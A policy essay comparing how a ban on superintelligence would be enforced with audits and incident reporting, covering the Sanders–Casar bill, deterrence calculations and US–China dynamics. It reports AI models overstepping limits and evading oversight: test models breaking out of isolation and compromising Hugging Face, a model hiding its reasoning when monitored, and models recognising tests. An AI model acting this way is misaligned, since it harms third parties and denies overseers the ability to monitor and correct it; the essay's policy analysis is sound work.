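# Enforcing a Ban on Superintelligence, Compared with Audits and Incident Reporting

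## What a ban and a reporting regime each have to do

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that substantially exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies are trying to build it. Some legislators, researchers and campaigners want governments to ban its development, mainly because they doubt that humans could control it. Their critics reply that no government could enforce such a ban, or that enforcement would mean monitoring general-purpose computing and policing research. Many of these critics would prefer to have outsiders audit the companies and to legally require the companies to report dangerous incidents.

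In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, where it is unlikely to pass, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced his own prohibition bill on 8 September, according to the campaigner Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. At the end of September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed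 to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The Future of Life Institute's 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should keep in force until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the step. The Institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Signatories include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and the Duke and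 Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 early signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Later counts differ: the statement's own site has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, while the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters has shown 134,015.

Along with the statement, the Institute released a US poll, which Hardin (2026) summarised in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. In the poll, 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not support this conclusion, because the remaining 95%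 would include anyone without an opinion.

The organisers left open who would judge whether a scientific consensus exists, and how any government would enforce the prohibition in the meantime. The signatories also disagree about whether to call the proposal a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, as quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Enforcement would look much the same under Russell's description, because an authority would still have to stop people from building superintelligence until someone satisfied the conditions.

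### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day, and the companies that build them are frontier developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train these models. Engineers set up a large network of simple processing units and feed it examples, rather than writing out the model's behaviour line by line. Each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the units. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold whatever the model has learned.

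To build an AI system, developers need data, which they gather from across the internet and clean. They also need algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the methods for training it, and compute, meaning the computing work and the hardware that does it. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most compute, with the developer running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer refines the model on narrower material, or has it attempt problems and rewards good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

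All of that is training. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to plan a trip. The weights stay fixed while the chips compute an answer. An enforcer who forbids new models but allows existing ones has to tell training from inference, and the two overlap. When a developer rewards a model for good answers, the model first has to produce them, so part of training is inference. Developers have also found that a model often solves harder problems if it works through more intermediate steps before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pre-training runs.

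Training is usually measured by the total number of FLOP in the whole run. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Such figures are mostly outside estimates, because developers publish little about their training. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, a realistic average, one chip would need more than 6,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 20,000 chips would need about four months.

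A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. For example, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the figure just given. Thresholds appeal to lawyers because a developer can work out before starting a run whether it will cross the line. But a fixed threshold permits more capable models each year, because better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same compute.

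### Bans, pauses, audits and incident reports

A ban is a legal prohibition on developing superintelligence, whether by national law or by treaty. It may be permanent or, as in the 2025 statement, last until certain conditions hold. A pause temporarily halts advanced AI development in general until stated conditions are met, so it also stops work on systems that fall well short of superintelligence. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to pause the development of more powerful models for six months. None of the major companies complied, as Castanet noted, and Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, was setting up his own AI company at the time. Because the letter had no authority behind it, its failure is evidence about voluntary restraint under competition, but little evidence about what a law with penalties would do.

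In an audit, people outside the developer's control examine its models, records or conduct. Audits are meant to provide an independent check, since the companies now do much of their own safety testing. An incident report notifies an authority that a specified kind of harm, failure or near miss has occurred. Unlike incident reports, audits can take place on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

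"Superintelligence" has no settled definition. The organisers described it in the preamble to their statement as systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but their press release used "most" instead of "essentially all". Scher and colleagues distinguish it from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would perform at human level across all cognitive domains and would probably come first. The White House uses the phrase in a different sense. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, as Business Standard reported in *US AI accord*, so the accord of that name covers advanced AI in general.

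### Four tasks of enforcement

Anyone who enforces a ban or a reporting duty on dangerous AI has to define what the rule covers, detect it, respond before the harm is done, and reach everyone able to cause it. A ban succeeds only if the authorities stop the forbidden act before someone completes it, whereas a reporting duty succeeds once people who can do something about the act know of it.

People who draft a ban must define something nobody has built yet, in terms a court can apply before it is finished. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, argues that definitions of prohibited development should be as crisp as possible, and that grey areas are tolerable only for powerful general systems that society has to manage rather than forbid. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute and supports a prohibition, so he is setting this standard for his own side. It is hard to meet. In *The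 Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that this describes models already on sale. A compute threshold is far crisper, but it limits the amount of computation and so restricts dangerous abilities only indirectly.

A reporting duty is easier to draft than a ban because an event only has to be classified after it has happened. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A rule requiring companies to report whenever a model enters another organisation's computers without permission would cover this incident, and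 nobody would have to decide how intelligent the model was. Drafting mistakes also do less harm in a reporting rule. One that is too broad leads companies to file some useless reports, whereas a ban that is too broad halts legitimate work and one that is too narrow lets the dangerous project go ahead.

Detecting a breach of a ban means finding people who have strong reasons to hide. Scher and colleagues think detection is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. Software would be much harder to police because, as Aguirre observes, it crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy. If inspectors find a building with 20,000 chips in it, they still have to establish whether the owner is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Testing the model may not settle this, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026*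 describes an "evaluation gap" between what models do in tests and in use, and notes that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested.

A reporting duty relies mainly on the company itself for information about incidents. The July break-in had a victim outside OpenAI who could, in principle, have reported it. But when a model misbehaves entirely within its developer's systems, perhaps only a few employees will know, and outsiders understand little about the models that companies use internally. Audits can partly fill this gap, because an auditor who can read the logs may find an incident that the company missed or wanted to keep quiet. How much an auditor finds will depend on their access and method, and the White House Accord does not prescribe a single way of testing.

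To enforce a ban, the authorities must act before a training run finishes, and the time they have depends on how many chips the developer has. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips take a little over three weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and 10,000 chips take a little over two days. Once the run is over, the weights can be copied, and if the developer publishes them, nobody can recall them. Inspectors who waited for signs of a run in progress would often arrive too late, which is a reason to require permission before training starts.

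A report, by contrast, normally follows the event. By the time OpenAI made its disclosure, the models had already been inside Hugging Face's systems. Such a disclosure can help others prevent the next case by tightening the isolation of their test environments or halting certain tests. A reporting duty therefore protects people if serious failures come after smaller ones of the same kind, and if someone with the power to intervene reads the reports and acts on them. It offers much less protection against a first failure that is also irreversible, which is the kind most advocates of a ban have in mind.

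A ban also has to cover every developer capable of the forbidden act. Aguirre points out that a developer can generally avoid a local ban by moving elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped without global enforcement, developers in another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough figures from people who favour a worldwide agreement, but critics of a ban make the same point about rivals abroad. The number of capable developers may also grow through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it does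 spread existing abilities to people with far fewer chips.

Gaps in coverage weaken a reporting duty less than they weaken a ban. If only the six companies in the White House Accord had to report, regulators would still learn what went wrong at those six, and some of the lessons would apply elsewhere. Anthropic and Meta, for instance, have disclosed incidents in which a model under test reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems, much as OpenAI's did. But regulators would learn nothing from the scheme about developers outside it, and people who run a secret programme will not file reports.

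## The arguments for and against a ban

Advocates of a ban argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, that a loss of control could be permanent, that competition prevents any one developer from stopping, and that governments could enforce a ban if they agreed on one. Some critics think the danger is much smaller. Others accept that there is a danger but think a ban would give up too many benefits, give governments too much power over computing, or help China.

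### The case for a ban

In an essay for Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that research on controlling AI is falling further behind its capabilities, and that no technical solution in sight would keep humans in charge of systems far more capable than themselves. Because a model's behaviour comes from training, even its developers cannot fully explain how it works. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people understand about 3% of what happens inside AI models.

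People can use something safely without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, but they could observe its effects on patients. Some ways of observing AI are becoming less reliable. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of misconduct. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can fill this reasoning with irrelevant remarks and still answer correctly, which an earlier OpenAI model struggled to do. In some tests Astra hides much of its thinking, especially when testers make it aware that they are monitoring it. This would make any harmful aims harder to find, though it does not show that the model has them.

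Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. Advocates of a ban doubt that this would work for superintelligence, because a system that could overpower people could also stop them from correcting it. The most pessimistic advocates, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that human extinction would be inevitable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, as do Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty to limit training runs.

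Max Tegmark's argument for a ban applies even if catastrophe is far from inevitable. He made it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a debate with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tegmark said that companies must satisfy independent experts that medicines, cars and aircraft are safe enough before selling them, and that AI companies should have to do the same. The burden of proof would fall on developers, and superintelligence would stay banned until one of them met it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% could accept this argument and still reject Yudkowsky and Soares's.

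Many people inside the companies agree that competition keeps them from slowing down. In mid-2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter, reproduced in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. The letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, did not call for a ban or an immediate slowdown.

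Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, yet all of them would prefer that everyone held back. A company can still stop for a while, as OpenAI did when it paused its own training after its models broke into Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that the race "is not a law of nature" but "the product of choices", as Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reported. The advocates' premise is easiest to defend as a claim about long halts, which no leading company has tried.

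Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban because advanced AI depends on a narrow supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and most of the designs come from Nvidia. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, used freely available images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

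Miotti adds that the opportunity is temporary. Within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make the necessary resources too small to monitor. That is a reason to act quickly, but it also counts against a ban meant to be permanent, since inspectors would eventually lose the means of detection he relies on.

Someone who accepts all four claims still has to choose between a permanent ban, a ban with conditions for lifting it, and a pause. The claim about competition also implies that a national law is not enough, since rivals abroad would put the same pressure on a government. Miotti accepts this and calls for an international prohibition that includes a US ban.

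### Doubt about the threat

Ball told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a podcast, that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years is at least 80%, but he doubts that it would turn on people. He argues that the most successful conquerors of modern times are businesses, so an AI that wanted power would do better to trade than to fight. He also thinks that intelligence alone cannot solve every problem. A dangerous AI would need access to the physical world, and people replace physical equipment slowly. For example, some of today's nuclear submarines will be in service until the 2050s.

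The argument about trade is only partly reassuring, because an AI that became powerful through commerce could still leave humans with little say over their future. Ball himself describes futures in which AI does most of the thinking and most people have little left to do. He also concedes that if AI is producing great wealth, it will be very hard to tell whether anyone has solved the problem of making it share human aims. If he is right, years of profitable and cooperative behaviour would not show that a system was safe. His point about equipment is stronger, because the need to build things like submarines would give people time to notice trouble, but an AI could attack computer networks without new equipment of that kind.

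In the debate with Tegmark, Ball added that the leading companies would not release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. But models can be dangerous at other times too, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

The two sides also give very different probabilities. When the host pressed him, Ball put the chance of doom at 0.01%, but he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Hindustan Times. These are personal judgements, and there are no past superintelligences to test them against. Hubinger's greater knowledge of current models than most people have does not make him a reliable forecaster of systems nobody has built. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Security Council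 that the exact figure does not matter because even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe would be unacceptable.

### Lost benefits

The figure does matter once the comparison includes the benefits. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" in an ITIF statement (2026). He expects more capable AI to speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. A lot of investment is also at stake. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032.

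The case for a ban depends heavily on the risk of extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence went well and prevented 2% of those deaths, it would save 1.2 million lives a year. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.01% chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, fewer than a single year's delay would cause. At a 10% chance, the expected deaths come to 800 million, and a ban could last more than 600 years before the delay caused as many. The calculation assumes that a ban would remove the whole risk, which favors the ban, and it leaves out future generations, which favors the critics. Still, two people who value lives in the same way could reach opposite conclusions about a ban because one shares Ball's estimate of the risk and the other shares Hubinger's.

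Advocates reply that a ban on superintelligence would preserve most of AI's benefits. Tegmark is enthusiastic about self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Semafor's *View* argues that existing AI could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, because companies have not yet built the data centres and infrastructure to use it fully.

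Ball answers that no law could draw the line so neatly. He imagines an AI that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, compressed decades of science into a few years and surpassed every human at programming, without posing the dangers that Tegmark fears. A ban using any workable definition of superintelligence would probably forbid it. In 2025 Ball expected such a system by about 2030, and AI already has some of these abilities. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe AI as regularly making breakthroughs in mathematics and as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. As such systems become more useful, a broadly worded ban would block more of their benefits.

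### State power over computing

Ball also fears that a ban meant to prevent a dangerous concentration of power could create a new one. Under the 2025 statement, developers would have to wait for a scientific consensus on safety. But Ball argues that to find out whether a system is safe, researchers have to build at least large parts of it and study them under tight constraints, rather than speculate. If the law allowed only a specially authorised group to do this, that group would have a monopoly, perhaps in the form of a "global governmental cartel".

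Thierer and Thielman object to government control more generally. They describe the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as a plan for comprehensive control over AI and advanced computation, with a new cabinet department to monitor the technology, and see it as a threat to free speech. An enforcer would need to know a lot about who is using large numbers of chips and for what. How intrusive that would be depends on how much inspectors could learn without reading customers' data, which is an engineering question.

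Tegmark replied to Ball that a law need not define superintelligence. Regulators could list the harms society will not accept and leave each company to show independent experts that its system would not cause them. He gave the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. Regulators avoid a repeat by requiring clinical trials that measure every side effect, not by banning drugs that damage limbs. Tegmark wrongly said the drug had harmed over 100,000 American babies. The US regulator refused to approve it, and nearly all of the roughly 10,000 affected babies were born in other countries. The actual history supports his argument better, because it shows an approval requirement preventing a disaster.

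Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system. Licensing would let several private companies continue, so it would largely avoid the monopoly that Ball fears, but it would also allow superintelligence as soon as one company persuaded the experts. Ball doubted that the experts could do their job, because nobody can prove that a system will never cause a catastrophe. Aviation regulators set standards for thousands of parts and procedures, down to the chemistry of turbine blades, rather than asking for proof that an aircraft will never crash. Tegmark agreed, and said that AI companies could likewise work out the details as long as they demonstrated an acceptable overall failure rate. Engineers can estimate that rate for aircraft from millions of flights, but nobody has comparable data for superintelligence.

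Some critics suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that labs calling for government intervention want protection from competitors. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asks why a few dominant firms should write the rules for everyone. This objection is stronger against licensing than against a ban, because large companies can afford licensing more easily than small ones, while a ban would hit the largest developers first.

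Ball's most general worry is that early regulation is hard to undo. He told 80,000 Hours that people are still far from understanding the problem, and that rules written now could lock society into a bad path. Advocates of a ban can make a similar argument for their side, because a superintelligence that nobody could switch off would be harder to undo than any law.

### Preparing now and slowing later

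Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, want to prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they examine the employees' letter and find some support for its claim that companies are moving towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. They also warn that slowing AI could delay cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour.

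Under their plan, the government would first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research and into safety work or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Meanwhile, Fist and colleagues recommend 23 measures that they think would be worth taking even if the danger proves small. These include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and research on verification so that distrustful countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement. They rule out measures that would put more cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage or set up a regulator likely to be misused.

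This position answers much of the complaint about lost benefits, since nothing slows down until a threshold is crossed. It also partly avoids the lock-in Ball describes. But it depends on officials recognising the threshold in time, and the companies hold much of the information they would need. If progress sped up as suddenly as the employees fear, the government might have only weeks to act. Miotti would add that waiting has its own drawback if monitoring becomes harder each year.

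The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus also rejects the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a permanent ban by one country, but he thinks a temporary pause, possibly for several years, may be necessary, and he supports a federal AI agency.

### When the threat of detection deters

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to break a ban in secret. It gains G if it finishes undetected, and loses S if the authorities discover the project in time to stop it. Let p be the chance of timely detection. Breaking the ban is then worth (1 − p)G − pS on average, while obeying it is worth nothing. The developer does better to obey when the first amount is below zero, which is the case when

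p > G/(G + S).

If the gain from breaking the ban is 1 and the penalty is 9, a detection chance above 10% is enough to deter a developer, but if those values are swapped, the chance must be above 90%. The authorities must also detect the violation before the developer finishes, because a developer that has finished already has the gain and might be able to resist punishment.

A company executive might be close to the 10% case. The Sanders–Casar bill provides for up to 20 years in prison, and an executive can become very rich without breaking the law. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance is closer to the 90% case. Miotti suggests export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against countries that defy the ban, but the penalty has to be nine times the expected gain to bring the threshold down to 10%. Such a government would consider few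 penalties short of war that large.

The result changes if the violator believes that superintelligence might kill him too. Let q be the probability he assigns to this, and D the loss he would suffer. An undetected success is now worth (1 − q)G − qD to him instead of G. In the difficult case, where G = 9 and S = 1, let D be 100. If he thinks the chance of death is 5%, the value of success falls from 9 to 3.55, and the chance of detection needed to deter him falls from 90% to 78%. If he thinks the chance of death is 8%, the detection chance needed falls to 22%. Above about 8.3%, he would not build superintelligence even with no chance of detection.

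Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that could overpower every government. A leader who truly believed this would need little policing, which is why advocates of a ban put so much effort into persuading people of the danger.

However, the calculation assumes that if the violator holds back, nobody else will build superintelligence. Suppose instead that he is certain a rival will build it, with the same risk to him. He then faces that risk whether or not he obeys, so it gives him no reason to obey. The chance of detection needed to deter him becomes (1 − q)G/((1 − q)G + S), which is still above 89% whether q is 5% or 8%. Fear of superintelligence therefore deters people only to the extent that they trust others to hold back. Under a treaty, verification helps both by catching violators and by reassuring those who would rather comply.

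Persuasion also works least well on the people who most need deterring. Somebody who thinks superintelligence is deadly is unlikely to build it, so an enforcer has to worry about the most optimistic developer capable of building it, who may put q close to zero.

### Slowing alone and slowing together

Anthropic has provided a small test of unilateral restraint. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its own security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would continue if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks "substantial"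 because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how long Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic has postponed one training run and not the rest of its research.

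Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after training a new frontier model, during which it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. According to Lifland, the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that 60 days would postpone superintelligence by about four months and 14 days would postpone it by 37 days. Research would continue in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. This result does not independently support Lifland's, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. Both analyses imply that the details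 of a slowdown matter more than its announced length.

Outsiders cannot easily check a delay of this kind. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the software blog Tech Trenches, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The post still accepts that the company postponed something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the earlier changes of pace but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions. Anthropic has said much the same about a joint pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports the company's view that the leading labs would all have to take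 part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

Amodei nevertheless opposes a full stop. He calls it "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can make it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the first reason applies only to a pause that leaves China out. He asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. It would be useful to ask the same of ITIF, which warns that a US ban would give China a strategic advantage "without eliminating the underlying risks". This warning is a strong objection to the Sanders–Casar bill if no treaty follows it, but it barely applies to a treaty that China keeps.

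It is uncertain how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work. Those companies distil American models, copy proven techniques and buy training material cheaply once it is a few months old. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap would shrink by less than the length of the slowdown. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would probably reduce the American lead but not eliminate it.

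This supports a modest slowdown, but not a permanent ban by one country. If American companies stopped for good, Chinese companies could still copy everything published before the stop. After that they would progress more slowly, with nobody ahead of them to copy, but an American law wouldn't stop them, and they would eventually close any lead measured in months.

Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. They think that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far more than the American lead allows. Their plan differs from the Sanders–Casar ban because it treats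 a unilateral halt as a first step that the government can reverse.

### What the American and Chinese governments want

President Trump opposes international regulation. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", and had earlier said that only China would gain from slowing AI down. The next day, Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that their companies were prepared to slow down if safety required it. Both called for international incident reporting systems, and Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate a pause with President Xi Jinping, as Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated over nuclear weapons.

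Trump's position may be less fixed than his speeches suggest. Ball, who worked in his White House, thinks Trump is more willing than Joe Biden was to make a deal with China. That opinion is about Trump's general attitude, however, and is not evidence that he wants a deal on superintelligence.

China's top diplomat has told reporters that Beijing is "accelerating the establishment of a global AI cooperation organization", according to Semafor. Such a body could host negotiations, but joining it would not commit China to a ban, a pause or inspections. The Chinese industry has shown some interest in restraint. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, signed the 2025 statement, for example. There is also a good deal of mistrust. American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models, and the Hindustan Times describes a viral post, supposedly by an engineer at the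 Chinese company DeepSeek, that compares Anthropic having superintelligence to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first.

People who favour preparation disagree about how to treat China in the meantime. Fist and colleagues would extend the American lead to buy time and gain leverage in negotiations. But a larger lead could convince Chinese leaders that a slowdown is meant to keep them behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, and the researcher Ege Erdil agreed in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty.

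### What argument alone cannot settle

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how soon AI will surpass every human expert. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces such AI before 2029, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They also disagree about how well the good behaviour of today's models predicts the way far more powerful models would treat people. Yet both think the situation calls for a serious plan, so people may not need to agree on the forecast to agree on preparing.

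Forecasts can also change quickly. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues expected this to happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The main reason was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast could easily change again.

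The deterrence example shows what an enforcer would need, but not whether an enforcer could achieve it. The chance of detecting a forbidden project in time depends on how much computing it would use, how much of that computing inspectors could see, and whether researchers could continue in secret. Some critics fear that a ban would leave only secret programmes running. Advocates expect such programmes to be discovered because the industry is so large. Neither side can prove its case by reasoning about incentives, because the difficulty of finding a project depends on whether it needs 100 chips or 100,000.

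## What the legal texts forbid and what they require to be reported

A law has to define which projects it forbids before inspectors can look for them. The texts of the American ban bill and the audit and reporting rules show whom each one covers, what triggers it and what officials may do about a breach, but not whether anyone complies.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate. A system that meets either of the bill's two definitions of artificial superintelligence would be illegal. The first covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to the sponsors' press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The second covers AI capable of destroying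 or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

The sponsors narrowed the definition before they introduced the bill. Their first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks, along with any system that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that equalled human professionals in many fields would have met that test, but it does not meet the new one. The new wording still leaves open which humans a model should be compared with. If a model wrote better code than most people but worse code than the best programmers, a court would have to choose the comparison. There is also no agreed list of domains, so lawyers could argue over whether programming is one domain or several.

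The bill also bans systems that fall well short of superintelligence. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, it names six "precursor" traits, meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, gave as an example of what the bill would prohibit.

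Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these traits. Deployment includes use inside the company that built the system, so a developer could not avoid the ban by withholding the system from the public. The ban on possession would cover a hobbyist who downloads a model's weights, and the ban on funding would cover investors.

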